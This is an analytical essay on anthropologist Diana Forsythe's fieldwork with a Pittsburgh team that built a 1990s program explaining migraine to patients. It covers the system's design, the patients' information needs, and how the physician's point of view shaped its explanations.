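# Diana Forsythe's ethnography of a computer system that explained migraine to patients

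## The migraine project and how its program worked

Diana Forsythe was an anthropologist who studied the people who build computer systems. In the early 1990s she joined a team at the University of Pittsburgh that was building an artificial intelligence program to answer migraine patients' questions. Her job was to find out, in clinics and interviews, what patients wanted to know, and she also studied how her colleagues designed the program. In *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System* (1995), Forsythe described what the fieldwork had contributed to the design. A year later, in "New Bottles, Old Wine", she argued that the finished program still presented migraine from the physician's point of view. People still read her work because the problem is general. Designers' beliefs about users end up in their software, whether or not anyone has examined them. The publisher of *Studying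 Those Who Study Us*, a collection of Forsythe's essays that appeared after her death in 1997, puts this problem first among the questions still facing the social study of science and technology.

### The team and its grant

The US National Library of Medicine funded the project under grant LM05299. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a three-year period, from 1 May 1991 to 30 April 1994, but Forsythe's biography in a conference programme, Gregory and Katzenberg's *Where Is the Patient in Patient-centered User-oriented Design in Health Care Systems* (1996), has "four-year". The work probably outlasted the award, since the team was still revising its main technical paper, Buchanan, Moore and colleagues' *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (1995), in October 1994.

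Bruce Buchanan, that paper's first author, was a computer scientist who had co-edited a 1984 book on rule-based expert systems. Johanna Moore, also a computer scientist, had developed the method the program used to compose its explanations. Giuseppe Carenini, another computer scientist, worked with her on generating text. Stellan Ohlsson was a psychologist interested in how people learn and misunderstand technical material. Gordon Banks was the neurologist. Forsythe, the anthropologist, held a post in the computer science department.

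Since 1986 Forsythe had been studying artificial intelligence and medical informatics, the field that applies computers to medical information. She wanted to know what anthropology could contribute to the design of clinical systems, and what their builders took for granted about users and knowledge.

Forsythe's method was ethnography, the anthropological study of people in their own setting through long observation, interviews and analysis of what they take for granted. Much of it consists of participant observation, in which the researcher takes part in the activity she is studying. Baskerville and Myers, in *Design Ethnography in Information Systems*, distinguish the traditional ethnographer, who takes part without trying to change anything, from the design ethnographer, who gets actively involved. Forsythe's role combined the two. She mostly watched in the clinic, but within the team she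 was a colleague who was supposed to influence the product. This gave her unusually good access to the designers and also made her partly responsible for what she later criticised.

### Why migraine patients needed explanations

The team started from the observation that doctors explain little to patients, who ask few questions. Buchanan and colleagues cited Candace West's study of 21 recorded consultations, in which patients asked 9% of the 771 questions, and another study in which physicians spent less than 1% of the total talking time on explanation. Moore and Ohlsson (1992), in *Educating Migraine Patients Through On-Line Generation of Medical Explanations*, attributed this partly to specialists' lack of time and partly to training, since nobody teaches doctors to talk to people who lack their expertise. They also thought professional pride played a part, because doctors take much less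 pride in explaining "the same seemingly simple matters over and over again" than in diagnosis and cure.

A treatment can fail because the patient misunderstands it. Some migraine drugs stop an attack and work only if the patient takes them as it begins. Others prevent attacks, and the patient has to take them on a regular schedule, even without a headache. Moore and Ohlsson describe a patient who complains that a preventive drug does not work. When questioned, the patient may reveal that they stopped taking the drug once the headaches stopped, and that the headaches then came back.

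Migraine suited the project for other reasons too. No laboratory test distinguishes it from cluster headache or tension headache, so a doctor has to diagnose it from a detailed history, which takes time to collect. About half of patients do not get enough relief from the first treatment. Finding the right drug and dose can take many visits, and some patients grow impatient and change doctors.

In the grant proposal, the team promised that the system would save physicians' time by collecting patients' histories beforehand and explaining the doctor's instructions afterwards. The team expected better explanations to improve compliance, the medical term for following the prescribed treatment. In support, Buchanan and colleagues cited largely correlational research linking good communication to patient satisfaction, and satisfaction to compliance. This research was a decent reason to build the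 system, but it did not establish that explanations from a computer would have the same effect.

### From the questionnaire to the printout

The result was a knowledge-based system, a program that draws conclusions or produces text from facts and rules its builders have written down explicitly. The best-known programs of this kind were expert systems, which combined a general procedure for drawing inferences with formalised knowledge of a specialty. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), they dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s but were held back by knowledge engineering, the work of extracting experts' knowledge and putting it into formal notation. This work was difficult because experts often could not articulate what they knew.

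The migraine program used the same sort of notation for a different purpose. Buchanan, Carenini and colleagues (1998), in *Designing computer-based frameworks that facilitate doctor–patient collaboration*, contrasted it with MYCIN, an earlier medical expert system, because it made no diagnoses. The migraine program's knowledge base held definitions (a migraine episode is a kind of non-organic headache episode, lasting from several hours to three days) and particular facts, such as that the antidepressant nortriptyline is also a preventive drug for migraine.

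The design called for the patient to fill out a questionnaire on a computer before seeing the doctor. The team called this questionnaire the history-taker. It had 26 modules of one to five screens each and 104 possible questions, though the average patient would see about 50, because some appeared only after particular answers to earlier ones. Patients used a mouse to tick boxes and to click on regions of a drawing of a head to show where it hurt. One screen listed possible headache triggers in the surroundings, such as flickering lights and a tight hat or necktie.

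Individual doctors could drop questions, but each omission limited what the program could do later. Without a patient's age and sex, for example, it could not leave out pregnancy warnings for patients who did not need them. After the first trials, the team added a way for patients to ask what a term meant or why the questionnaire included a question.

The answers went into a printed summary for the doctor and into the patient model, a stored description of one patient that the program used to tailor its text. The summary, which the doctor was meant to scan just before and during the consultation, had headings such as onset, duration and family history. It included the negatives that matter for diagnosis ("No neck stiffness"). When a patient returned, the history-taker's questions would cover whether the old facts still held and how the prescribed treatment had gone.

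After the examination, a doctor, a nurse or, during the project, a fieldworker had to type in the diagnosis and prescription before the program could explain anything. The entry screen prompted for missing information and warned of interactions with drugs the patient was already taking.

The patient then returned to the computer and read an information sheet on the screen, which gave the diagnosis, related it to her symptoms, and then covered triggers, treatment and side effects. Carenini, Mittal and Moore (1994), in *Generating Patient-Specific Interactive Natural Language Explanations*, gave the example of Inderal, a migraine drug that lowers the maximum heart rate. A sedentary patient will hardly notice this, but someone who exercises hard may have to cut back, so the program explained the side effect differently depending on what the patient had reported about her lifestyle. She could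 click on highlighted words for more information, continue for as long as she wanted, and take home a printout of the whole exchange.

### How a goal became a sentence

Most explanation programs of the time printed stored passages, some with blanks for names and drugs. Moore's method instead began with a communicative goal, a description of the effect a piece of text should have on the reader. One of the team's examples is "Make the hearer know about the side effects of Inderal."

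A component called the text planner took the goal and searched a library of strategies, which the team called operators. Each operator had three parts:

- the effect that it could achieve;
- the conditions under which it applied, which the planner checked against the medical knowledge, the patient model and the record of the conversation so far;
- the steps that would achieve the effect, most of them further goals.

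The planner replaced the goal with the operator's steps, looked for operators that could achieve those steps, and repeated this until only simple acts remained, such as informing the patient of one fact or recommending one action.

An early prototype, which Claudia Tapia programmed in 1991, shows this planning in its simplest form. When asked to compare preventive drug treatment with the kind that stops attacks, the program started from the goal that the patient should know the contrast between them. One operator split this goal into two subgoals: to state the category to which both treatments belong, and to make their contrasting attributes known. Another operator split the second subgoal into the differences in purpose, in when to take the drug, and in the headaches that each treatment suits. Each of these was a single fact, so the planning stopped there.

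The last stage, which turned the plan into English, was more basic. The program matched each simple act to a template, a ready-made sentence with gaps to fill, and chose the most specific one available. If it had one template for side effects in general and another for vomiting, it used the second for a drug that caused vomiting. The program varied its explanations mainly by choosing which sentences to include and in what order, and much less by changing their wording. The team extended the program by writing more operators. The prototype that Moore and Ohlsson described in 1992 had about 35, and by the time Carenini and colleagues wrote in 1994 there were about 280, most of them with conditions that referred to the individual patient.

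The planner also stored every finished plan, which made follow-up questions possible. Buchanan and colleagues illustrated this with "Camphor", their pseudonym for a 36-year-old woman whose appointment with a neurologist the fieldworkers had observed. Camphor never used the program herself. The team answered the questionnaire for her from the transcript of her visit, then imagined what she might click.

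Suppose, then, that she has read her information sheet and clicks on the word "migraine". A menu of five questions appears, and she picks "Will I have migraine my whole life?" The program translates this into a goal, which in its own notation reads:

`(ALLEVIATE-FEARS ?patient (FOREVER/CHRONIC ?disease))`

The terms with question marks are placeholders for the particular patient and disease. The planner checks its record and finds that the information sheet has already achieved this goal. Two operators could have achieved it, and both apply to women who have not yet reached menopause. The first has one step, which is to make the patient believe that migraine improves after menopause. The second has that step and another, which is to make her believe that migraine improves with age.

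When composing the sheet, the planner followed a rule of brevity and chose the first operator, which had the fewest steps. It must now choose a different one, and its rules for a repeated question favour the fuller version. Half of that version is the step about menopause, which is also recorded as done, so another rule inserts a reference back. The answer begins, "Not necessarily. As I said before, they may stop or alter with menopause." It adds that attacks often become less frequent with age in both men and women.

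This was sophisticated for the early 1990s, and a printed leaflet can't do anything like it. Camphor's question could be a plain request for a prognosis, but the program treats it as a fear to be alleviated because someone on the team had chosen that translation and written it in advance. Both operators that the team published contain only reassuring facts.

### Why patients could not type their questions

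The 1991 prototype accepted only three kinds of typed request: describe a treatment or drug, describe one property of it, or compare two. The team dropped typing from the later version. Software that could analyse any question in ordinary English did not exist, and Buchanan and colleagues pointed out that it would not have been enough, since patients would have typed many questions that the program lacked the knowledge to answer. The team could have taught patients a restricted form of English, but earlier research had found such languages hard to learn and frustrating to use. Patients pointed with a mouse instead, which worked even for people who could not type.

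Patients built their questions from menus. They could start from a main menu, choosing a type of question such as "Describe" and then the thing to be described, or click on a highlighted phrase in the text to get a list of the questions that applied to it. Clicking on "trigger factors" brought up a list that included a question on how to identify one's own triggers, which led to a further menu of categories such as diet, activities and natural phenomena. Whether hormones appeared there depended on the patient's sex. Clicking on "Inderal" and then "Compare" produced a list of every drug in the knowledge base. To support this, the program had to keep a link from each highlighted phrase to the plan that had produced it and the facts it expressed.

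The menus helped patients frame their questions and limited them to questions the program could answer. Buchanan and colleagues openly acknowledged wanting both. Because patients could ask only what the team had foreseen, the source of the list of questions mattered a great deal. Carenini and colleagues credited the list to fieldwork and analysis by Forsythe and two co-workers, Myra Brostoff and Nancy Bee.

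## What patients wanted to know and what the designers had expected

Forsythe, Brostoff and Bee were collecting information needs, which are things a patient or physician wants to know, whether or not they ask a question. People in a clinic often express these needs indirectly. For example, a patient who mentions that her uncle died of a stroke may want to know whether her own headaches mean the same thing, and counting only grammatical questions would miss this. Forsythe and Buchanan had encountered the same problem in an earlier observational study of what physicians want to know.

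Forsythe thought that people who built explanation systems had neglected this kind of research. In her 1995 article, she argued that such a program has to hold a dialogue with its users and tell them things they want to know in terms that make sense to them. Researchers had made much more progress on the dialogue, and were still producing programs that could converse about a subject although nobody had systematically studied what people wanted to know about it. The article discusses four uses of ethnography in the migraine project: rethinking the team's basic assumptions, investigating information needs, dealing with what Forsythe called the problem of perspective, and developing material for the explanations.

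### In the clinic and outside it

In their 1995 paper, Buchanan and colleagues reported 70 hours of observation at seven neurology-related sites in the Pittsburgh area. The fieldworkers sat in while 22 clinicians, from senior neurologists to medical students, saw 78 patients, 29 of them with headaches. They taped 36 of these visits. They also interviewed eight women and four men with migraine outside the clinic, for a little over an hour each.

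The team transcribed the tapes and examined what patients and doctors wanted to know, which explanations the doctors gave, how patients responded to them, and what each side took for granted about migraine.

Sitting in on consultations was the only way to see how doctors really explained things. But a patient can't raise much when the doctor asks nearly all the questions, and a frightening worry may be the hardest to bring up. In the interviews, people had an hour to talk without a doctor in the room, and they described in detail matters that had seldom come up during visits. Many migraine sufferers feared that their condition might kill them but tended not to tell their doctors so directly. The fear was reasonable, since some migraine symptoms are frightening in themselves and seem to patients like those of a brain tumour or a stroke. If the team had only recorded consultations, it would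 probably have concluded that few patients had this worry.

### Two expectations that failed

The designers at first expected migraine sufferers to want mostly textbook information about the physiology of migraine, the drugs and their side effects. They also expected patients to know rather little about their condition. The neurologists they consulted agreed on both points. Forsythe discussed the team's mistaken assumptions in a 1992 conference paper, "Using Ethnography to Build a Working System".

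Her colleagues accepted the correction. Moore and Ohlsson wrote in the same year that the team had first believed that patients are always interested in the physiological mechanism of their disease, and that doctors spend at least some time explaining it, "but we no longer believe this". Patients asked mainly for what Moore and Ohlsson called instrumental information, which they could act on, such as what triggers a headache. Doctors told the team that they rarely volunteered anything about physiology. Because the designers were reporting their own mistake, this is better evidence that the fieldwork changed their minds than Forsythe's word alone would be.

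Believing that patients knew little, the team had intended to build a conventional tutoring system, which teaches a subject to a beginner. The interviews showed that migraine patients typically knew a great deal, but that their knowledge differed in type from a neurologist's. Buchanan and colleagues called the physician's knowledge formal, meaning general medical knowledge learned in training, and the patient's informal, meaning particular knowledge gained by living with a condition. For example, a neurologist knows that irregular sleep can trigger migraine, while a patient may know that she gets a headache when she sleeps late on a Saturday and that coffee before nine sometimes prevents it.

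The team therefore redefined the program's purpose. It would support an exchange of information between patient and physician and, above all, help patients apply general medical facts to their own lives.

Informal knowledge can also be wrong. A physician had told the designers about a patient who discovered that red wine triggered her migraines, then decided she had been mistaken because one glass had done her no harm. But triggers only make an attack more likely, and their effects can add up, so wine and chocolate together may bring on a headache when neither would alone. One harmless glass is therefore very weak evidence that wine isn't a trigger. The patient had observed herself carefully enough but lacked the formal knowledge to interpret what she saw.

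Before the fieldwork, the team had checked its expectations by asking neurologists, which was the normal way to gather knowledge for an expert system. The neurologists knew migraine very well and spent their working days talking to people who had it, but they were still wrong about what those people most wanted to know. This isn't so surprising, since patients had seldom told them during consultations.

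### The list and the hierarchy

From the visits and interviews, the fieldworkers compiled a list of 166 information needs. Some items were patients' own words, and others were the fieldworkers' rewording of remarks that clearly conveyed a wish to know something. The list had seven headings:

- what a migraine headache is;
- the general causes of migraine;
- how a person's way of life can affect it;
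- triggers;
- its physiology, what it is like to have, and its medical implications;
- drug treatment;
- other questions about treatment.

The fieldwork was still going on in 1995, and the list was still growing. The program's menus took their everyday wording from the list. A patient who clicked on "visual symptoms" could ask "Do visual symptoms always occur before a migraine attack?", and the menu for migraine itself included "Are everyone's migraines the same?"

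A list like this doesn't show how much each question matters to the person who asks it. For that, the team proposed a hierarchy of concerns, with the most urgent at the top:

1. Is this something major, such as a stroke or a brain tumour?
2. How does this fit with what I have already noticed about my body and the way I live, for instance what I eat or my menstrual cycle?
3. What will I need to do about it, and how will it affect my everyday life, such as my work schedule or my ability to drive?
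4. Why is this happening to me? Is it an allergy, or did I inherit it?
5. What is a migraine headache anyway, and how does my drug work?

Most of the textbook material that the designers and neurologists had expected patients to want first is at the bottom of the hierarchy. Side effects are an exception. It doesn't mention them, but a drug that makes someone too drowsy to drive clearly belongs with the third question.

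Buchanan and colleagues thought that people move through these concerns over time, though not always in the same direction. Several of the people they interviewed pointed out that they had obviously survived every attack so far, but the pain of a severe attack still made them afraid that this one might be fatal. They knew the general facts about migraine but doubted, while the pain lasted, whether those facts applied to the attack they were having. So a person could understand her condition well and still return to the first question with each severe attack. Repeating the general facts would probably not help her much at that moment.

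The fear also made diagnosis more expensive. American patients with headaches usually had one or more expensive scans during diagnosis. Doctors often considered these scans medically unnecessary but ordered them to reassure the patient.

### How well the hierarchy holds up

The team was right to call the hierarchy a hypothesis. Buchanan and colleagues supposed that every migraine sufferer has a similar hierarchy, but admitted they did not know how long people take to move through it or how much they differ. The evidence came from 12 interviews and the observation of 29 headache patients around one city. People often reach a neurologist only after other treatment has failed, so the patients in the clinics may have been more worried than most. The 1995 paper doesn't report how many people mentioned a tumour or a stroke, or how the team decided which concern ranked above which.

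Even the visit the team used as its worked example complicates the ranking. The transcript shows that the patient, Camphor, wanted to know what caused her visual symptoms. Her question belongs at the bottom if she was asking about physiology, but at the top if she was worried that something was wrong with her brain, as anyone whose vision suddenly went wrong might reasonably be. Nobody can rank such a question without knowing why the patient asked it.

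The 16 people who later tried the program mainly criticized it for lacking information about the drugs they were taking, which raises another doubt. They may have wanted practical instructions more than pharmacology, but facts about the drugs evidently mattered to them.

Later studies support some levels better than others. For *Perceptions and Needs of Patients With Migraine*, Cottrell, Drew and colleagues (2002) ran four focus groups in Ohio with 24 people who had migraine. The participants talked about failing their children during attacks, fearing they would lose their jobs, and seeing doctors who brushed them off. Many worried about the long-term effects of strong medication and thought their doctors had not properly addressed this concern. Many also preferred working out a treatment plan with their doctor to getting generic educational material. All of this fits the third level very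 well.

Cottrell and colleagues did not report fear of a tumour or stroke among their themes. This is only weak evidence against the hierarchy, because every participant had already consulted a doctor about their headaches, and the moderator asked mostly about managing migraine and getting information on it. People at that stage may have stopped worrying about tumours, as the hierarchy would predict, or the subject may not have come up.

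A Greek study has a similar limitation. Vikelis, Kourlaba and colleagues (2025), in *The unmet needs in management, the treatment gap and the burden*, asked 16 members of patient associations whether they agreed with 45 statements, then held a three-hour discussion with nine of them. All the participants agreed that migraine can make people less productive at work and unable to carry out daily activities. In the discussion, they described living in fear of the next attack and said they wanted doctors to explain treatment clearly. These are again third-level concerns, except for the fear, which was of having another attack, not of dying in one.

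Three neurologists and a specialist in research methods drafted the 45 statements from the published literature. None mentions a tumour, a stroke or a fear of dying, so patients could not have shown such a fear in their answers even if all of them had it. One man in the discussion called brain scans pointless because migraine doesn't show up on them, which suggests that he was no longer worried about a tumour. But he was an active member of a patient association, and the Pittsburgh team would have expected someone like him to have stopped worrying about one.

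The second and fourth levels, where people try to fit their headaches into what they know about themselves, also have some support. In *Experiences and perceptions of people with headache*, a later interview study, a 52-year-old woman says she had wondered in turn about hormone replacement therapy, stress and her diet. But only 54% of the Greek participants agreed that people with migraine can usually identify what set off an attack. One said that a late night sometimes seemed to be the cause, but that at other times he stayed up all night and nothing happened. He had noticed the same inconsistency as the woman with the glass of red wine, and drew a more careful conclusion from it.

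So the middle of the hierarchy looks sound, but none of these later studies really tested the top. To test it fairly, researchers would need to interview people early, preferably before they have a diagnosis, and ask them openly what they are afraid of.

### What the fieldwork changed in the program

Patients rarely voiced their fear of a tumour or stroke, so the team put reassurance into every user's information sheet. Camphor read in hers that migraines are very rarely life-threatening and that patients sometimes worry about a brain tumour or stroke. She also read that she should not worry, because her normal physical examination made bleeding or a tumour very unlikely. Carenini and colleagues described such passages as tailoring the text to migraine patients as a class, as well as to the individual. Early fieldwork suggested that people with other types of headache worried about different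 things, so a version for them would need different passages.

This was a sensible decision even if the hierarchy is wrong in places. A few sentences about tumours would be little trouble for a reader who didn't fear having one, and could matter a lot to someone who did but would never have mentioned it. They might also alarm a person who had never thought of a tumour. The team did not publish a test of either effect.

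The fieldwork also influenced the order of the sheet, which dealt with these broad worries before it gave instructions about drugs. The order followed the hierarchy only in part, since Camphor's sheet began with her diagnosis and a description of migraine, which answers the question at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the reassurance came in the second paragraph. Buchanan and colleagues put the diagnosis first because they thought that a patient who saw how it accounted for her own symptoms would be more confident that it was correct and less afraid of something worse.

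Other worries from the fieldwork were less dramatic. According to Carenini and colleagues, migraine patients worried about whether hormonal medicines such as birth control pills were dangerous to take, about discrimination at work, and about how to avoid trigger foods and drinks around other people. A neurology textbook would cover the first worry, but probably not the other two.

The problem of perspective was partly one of vocabulary. Neurologists routinely divide migraine drugs into prophylactic, abortive and analgesic ones. Patients generally don't use these words, but the 1991 prototype did. When asked to compare treatments, it produced sentences like "Migraine prophylactic treatment is used to prevent migraine", which is little help to a patient who doesn't know what "prophylactic" means. Camphor's sheet explained that her Pamelor, a brand of nortriptyline, was meant to keep attacks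 from starting, not to relieve the pain.

The fieldworkers were only partly responsible for this improvement. The team also used sample information sheets that its own physician had written and others that local hospitals and clinics were handing out. For the program's strategies for building explanations, the team drew on explanations the fieldworkers had heard doctors give, popular books about migraine, and explanations the physicians and fieldworkers wrote themselves.

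### A wider idea of explanation

In earlier medical programs, "explanation" had meant only the program's justification of its own recommendation. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter in the 1984 book that Buchanan co-edited, describes a design in which the program records every deduction it makes during a consultation. A doctor who doubted the program's advice could ask for its reasons.

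An explanation that justifies a program's conclusion suits a doctor who has to decide whether to trust the program. But the migraine patient's diagnosis came from a person, and the program had no conclusion of its own to justify. Buchanan and colleagues write that she is likely to care more about how the diagnosis will affect her life, what her options are and how to follow the treatment. Moore's planner could answer follow-up questions and vary its answers, so the project had already moved from justification to dialogue.

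Forsythe's article ends by proposing that designers broaden the concept of explanation again, so that the dialogue includes more types of knowledge. After the interviews, informal knowledge was the obvious type to add. Such an explanation would have to start from what the patient had already worked out about her headaches, including what she had got wrong, and connect the medical facts to it. This would take much more than putting a neurologist's knowledge into plainer English, and Forsythe later concluded that the finished program had not achieved it.

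## How the physician's point of view entered the design

In her 1995 article, Forsythe listed "the problem of perspective" among the things ethnography could help a design team with. A year later, in "New Bottles, Old Wine", she argued that her own team had not solved it. The article, subtitled "Hidden Cultural Assumptions in a Computerized Explanation System for Migraine Sufferers", reappeared as a chapter of *Studying Those Who Study Us*. Forsythe used the migraine program as a case to examine how values and expectations get into technology. Her title refers to the neurologist's usual account of migraine as old wine in the new bottle of software.

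Her argument has four steps:

1. A knowledge-based system contains knowledge that its builders have stated, as facts and rules.
2. It also carries its builders' tacit assumptions.
3. The Pittsburgh team thought of its system as neutral.
4. Observation of the design work showed that the system repeated the assumptions and deletions of neurologists.

A tacit assumption is a belief that guides a design without anyone stating or examining it. The team's early belief that patients mainly wanted textbook information was tacit until the fieldwork exposed it. Deletion is Forsythe's word for what a description or a system systematically leaves out, and she had already applied it to the way expert-system builders described their own work. A deletion is a whole kind of fact that is missing because it did not occur to anyone that the program should contain it, rather than a single entry, such as a drug,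 that nobody has typed in yet.

The first step is true by definition. The second is easy to accept because the program treated "Will I have migraine my whole life?" as a fear to alleviate, even though nobody had entered a rule that people who ask about the future are frightened.

The claim about neutrality is harder to check, and it rests mostly on Forsythe's first-hand account. Buchanan and colleagues made no such claim in their 1995 paper, of which Forsythe was the third author. They described tacit assumptions as a common fault in other people's programs and suggested that these might help explain why users so often rejected medical software. They presented their own wrong assumptions as early mistakes that the fieldwork had corrected. A team that saw its work this way could easily believe it had dealt with the problem and stop looking for other tacit assumptions.

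Forsythe's evidence for the last step was what she had observed as a member of the team. Her observations can be checked against documents the team wrote for other purposes, beginning with its funding application.

### A problem about doctors' time

According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH 1992), the team's long-term goal was to make better use of physicians' time "and thus improve the quality of health care". The team was open about wanting to save physicians' time, but left unexamined the assumption that this would improve care. Saving a doctor's time improves a patient's care only if the doctor spends that time on something that helps patients, and if the computer explains things at least as well as the doctor would have.

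In the same summary, the team recognised that treatment depends on meeting patients' information needs as well as physicians'. But it proposed to base the design on "explanations actually given in the clinic", which meant studying what doctors were already telling patients. The interviews outside the clinic, in which people talked about their fear of dying, don't appear in the summary.

Before the project's fieldwork began, the team's proposal also listed what the knowledge base would cover: the physiological mechanisms of migraine, the common therapies, and their effects and side effects. When Buchanan and colleagues described the finished knowledge base, they listed triggers and symptoms instead of physiology but kept the rest almost word for word. The fieldwork therefore probably changed only one of the main headings.

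Buchanan and colleagues cited research showing that doctors ask nearly all the questions and explain very little, but they did not propose that doctors talk to patients differently. They wrote that more time for such conversations was "not a viable option" in American health care, and that they were not trying to change how health-care providers behaved. This was realistic for a small research project, but it meant that they treated the doctor's side of the consultation as fixed and designed the program around it.

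As a result, a patient waiting for her first appointment could answer the doctor's questions on the computer, but she could not use the explanation program to work out what she wanted to ask, because the program needed a diagnosis.

Others shared Forsythe's concern. In 1996 she sat on a conference panel whose organisers, Gregory and Katzenberg, asked why the patient "tends to disappear in design discussions" even when designers call their systems patient-centred.

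### Patients' questions, doctors' answers

The program's menus contained questions that migraine sufferers had asked. Its answers came from elsewhere.

For general medical terms, the team used part of the Semantic Network of the Unified Medical Language System, which supplied categories such as "disease or syndrome", "finding" and "therapeutic procedure". Buchanan and colleagues gathered the specific knowledge about migraine from their medical expert, medical textbooks and literature for patients. They called this "traditional knowledge acquisition". Experts usually write the literature for patients too, and the neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote one of the popular books the team consulted. The sources listed for the knowledge base do not include the fieldworkers' twelve and a half hours of taped interviews with migraine sufferers.

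In the team's worked example, Camphor clicks on "What causes visual symptoms?", a question that came from the fieldwork. She reads that symptoms "like the ones you reported" are produced by a temporary disturbance in the back part of the brain, which interprets visual information. The answer is clear and free of jargon, and it mentions her own case, but it is also a textbook answer. If she had asked because she was afraid of a stroke, reading about a disturbance in her brain might not reassure her.

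The program stored facts in two sets that followed the same division. One set covered diseases and drugs. Only the team could change it, and they did so while the system was not in use. The other covered individual patients, and the program added to it whenever somebody answered the questionnaire. Even if many patients had reported that heat relieved their headaches, the program's general account of migraine would have stayed the same until a member of the team revised it.

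This was a sensible precaution, because patients can draw the wrong conclusion from their own experience, and a single mistaken answer should not alter the medical advice that everyone else receives. But it also meant that the program treated only the neurologist's knowledge as general fact about migraine, and treated the patient's as data about one patient. Buchanan and colleagues had written that patients knew a great deal about their condition, though in a different way from neurologists.

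Even that data was mostly clinical. The patient model covered symptoms, past and current treatments, the diagnosis, the prescription, and relevant habits such as strenuous exercise. Buchanan and colleagues mention that it could also hold a patient's knowledge and preferences, but the program does not use a patient's beliefs about her illness in any of their worked examples.

The team also modelled some of the system's strategies for composing explanations on explanations that the fieldworkers had heard doctors give. Yet in the same paper, Buchanan and colleagues concluded that doctors' explanations "do not always successfully address patients' concerns".

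### What Camphor reported and what she read

The team published two documents produced from Camphor's case, a summary for her doctor and an information sheet for her. Both draw on what she said during her visit to the neurologist, so comparing them shows which parts of her story were included in the doctor's summary but left out of her information sheet. This comparison can be used to test Forsythe's claim without relying on Forsythe's article.

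| What Camphor reported | In the doctor's summary | In her information sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Spots of light and nausea before the worst headaches | Always present | Her vision problems and nausea, as support for the diagnosis |
| Confusion | Sometimes present | Described as common in migraine |
| Severe headaches in her father, brother and daughter | Listed | Described as "similar to yours" and as further evidence of migraine |
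| Dizziness, weakness and ataxia (loss of coordination) | Always present | Missing |
| Possible fever | Listed | Missing |
| Relief from heat, relaxation and sleep | Listed | Missing |
| A second, milder kind of headache several times a month | Has its own section | Missing |

Nearly everything that made it into the sheet from this list supports the diagnosis. That is what one would expect from the strategy behind the opening paragraph. One of the program's goals was to make the patient believe that the diagnosis was migraine, and the team published the operator that supplied the evidence. It has four steps:

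- inform the patient of the characteristic symptoms of migraine;
- remind her which of these she has reported;
- mention any other symptoms she has reported that are associated with migraine, and present them as typical;
- tell her that migraine is often hereditary.

This operator has no step for a symptom that doesn't fit the diagnosis. If the knowledge base did not connect weakness or fever with migraine, the operator could not mention them. Another rule may have removed them instead, perhaps to keep the sheet short. Either way, Camphor would have read an argument for the diagnosis that left out some of her symptoms.

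The sheet does not mention sudden weakness, dizziness or loss of coordination, and its next paragraph reassures her about tumours and strokes with the words "Do not worry." But these symptoms are well-known signs of a stroke, and if she was worried about having one, they were quite possibly the reason.

The sheet gives Camphor two reasons not to worry. The first is that she "[was] diagnosed as suffering from migraine", which won't help much if she doubts the diagnosis. The second is her normal physical examination. This is real evidence, and her neurologist presumably had her weakness and dizziness in mind when judging it. But the sheet gives her only the conclusion, and leaving out the doctor's reasoning is its clearest sign of the physician's point of view.

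Most of the rest of the sheet is about her three drugs. The instructions are detailed and careful, with six reminders to call, check with or report to the doctor, and practical advice such as what to suck for a dry mouth. But the sheet does not mention the heat, relaxation and sleep that Camphor had found helpful, even as things to try alongside the drugs. It also gives no guidance on her milder headaches, which she had more often than the severe ones. She would have had to work out for herself whether to take the same tablets for them.

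One passage, by contrast, builds on something Camphor had noticed. She had mentioned sleeping late at weekends, and the sheet suggests that she record her sleep to find out whether she gets more headaches on those days. If she does, she might try keeping regular hours. The passage connects her observation to a medical fact about triggers and gives her a way to test it. This comes close to the exchange of knowledge the team said it wanted, and shows that the software was capable of it.

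The sheet ends with advice to be patient. Finding a treatment takes trial and error, the first drug may not work completely, and Camphor should "take each one as prescribed in order to give it a chance to work" and come back to try again if it fails. She also reads that she and her doctor will need to work together. This is good advice, and it addresses a problem Buchanan and colleagues had described from the clinic's side, how to motivate patients to return after a treatment had apparently failed. But the sheet doesn't cover the obvious question from Camphor's side, which is how long to give a drug before asking for another one.

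The team chose this sheet as its published example, and on the whole it supports Forsythe, though a single sheet can't show what the program would have produced for everyone, and Camphor could have clicked through to more information.

### Accuracy and selection

The obvious defence of the team is that a medical program should be accurate. Neurologists know more about migraine than most patients do, and a program that repeated whatever patients believed could harm people. Such a program would have passed on the mistake of the woman who decided after one glass that red wine was safe.

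This is a good reason to let physicians judge whether a statement is true, but a weaker one for letting them decide which true statements a patient should read. A sentence reminding Camphor that heat and sleep had helped her would have been accurate about her own experience. A sentence on what her doctor had made of the weakness and dizziness would have been accurate too. The decision to include or omit these sentences therefore has to rest on something other than accuracy.

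Safety sometimes determines what a patient's sheet must include. Camphor's sheet warns her not to take more than three Ergostat lozenges in a day or six in a week. Without that warning, the sheet would be dangerous even if everything in it were true. Physicians clearly have to decide such matters, but most of the omissions in the table are not about safety.

The sheet reflected patients' concerns as well as the physician's. It included reassurance about tumours and strokes because migraine sufferers had told the fieldworkers that they feared these conditions. But although the fieldwork supplied the subject, someone still had to decide what to tell patients about it.

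People in the interviews were afraid of dying during a severe attack, when they would probably be at home and in pain, with no doctor to ask. They could have used help telling a bad migraine from an emergency. Camphor's sheet lists warning signs of trouble with her drugs, such as white fingertips and black stools, but no signs that a headache might be something other than migraine. Many neurologists would want to include those too, so the physician's point of view probably doesn't explain this gap on its own. The goal of convincing Camphor that she had migraine may have mattered just as much, since a list of exceptions would have worked against it.

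Forsythe claimed that the system still reflected the neurologists' point of view, even though the project had employed an anthropologist to find out what patients wanted. This claim is more specific than the observation that every program has a point of view because it includes some things and leaves out others. A sceptic might find that general observation unremarkable, but it still implies that anyone who believed the system was neutral was wrong.

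No technical limit kept the team from including what relieved a patient's headaches in the patient's sheet. The history-taker already recorded this information, and the program already printed it for the doctor. The team could probably have added it to the sheet with a few more operators.

It is harder to rule out that the program was simply unfinished. Buchanan and colleagues described a prototype from the first phase of a long project and admitted that its knowledge base was incomplete. The team may have filled some of the gaps in Camphor's sheet if it had had more time. One way to tell such gaps from deletions is to look at what the team planned to add. It was already working on links to online pharmaceutical databases to make the program's drug information current and complete. Buchanan and colleagues describe no comparable plan for adding what patients had learned about living with migraine.

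## Whether the program shifted power towards patients

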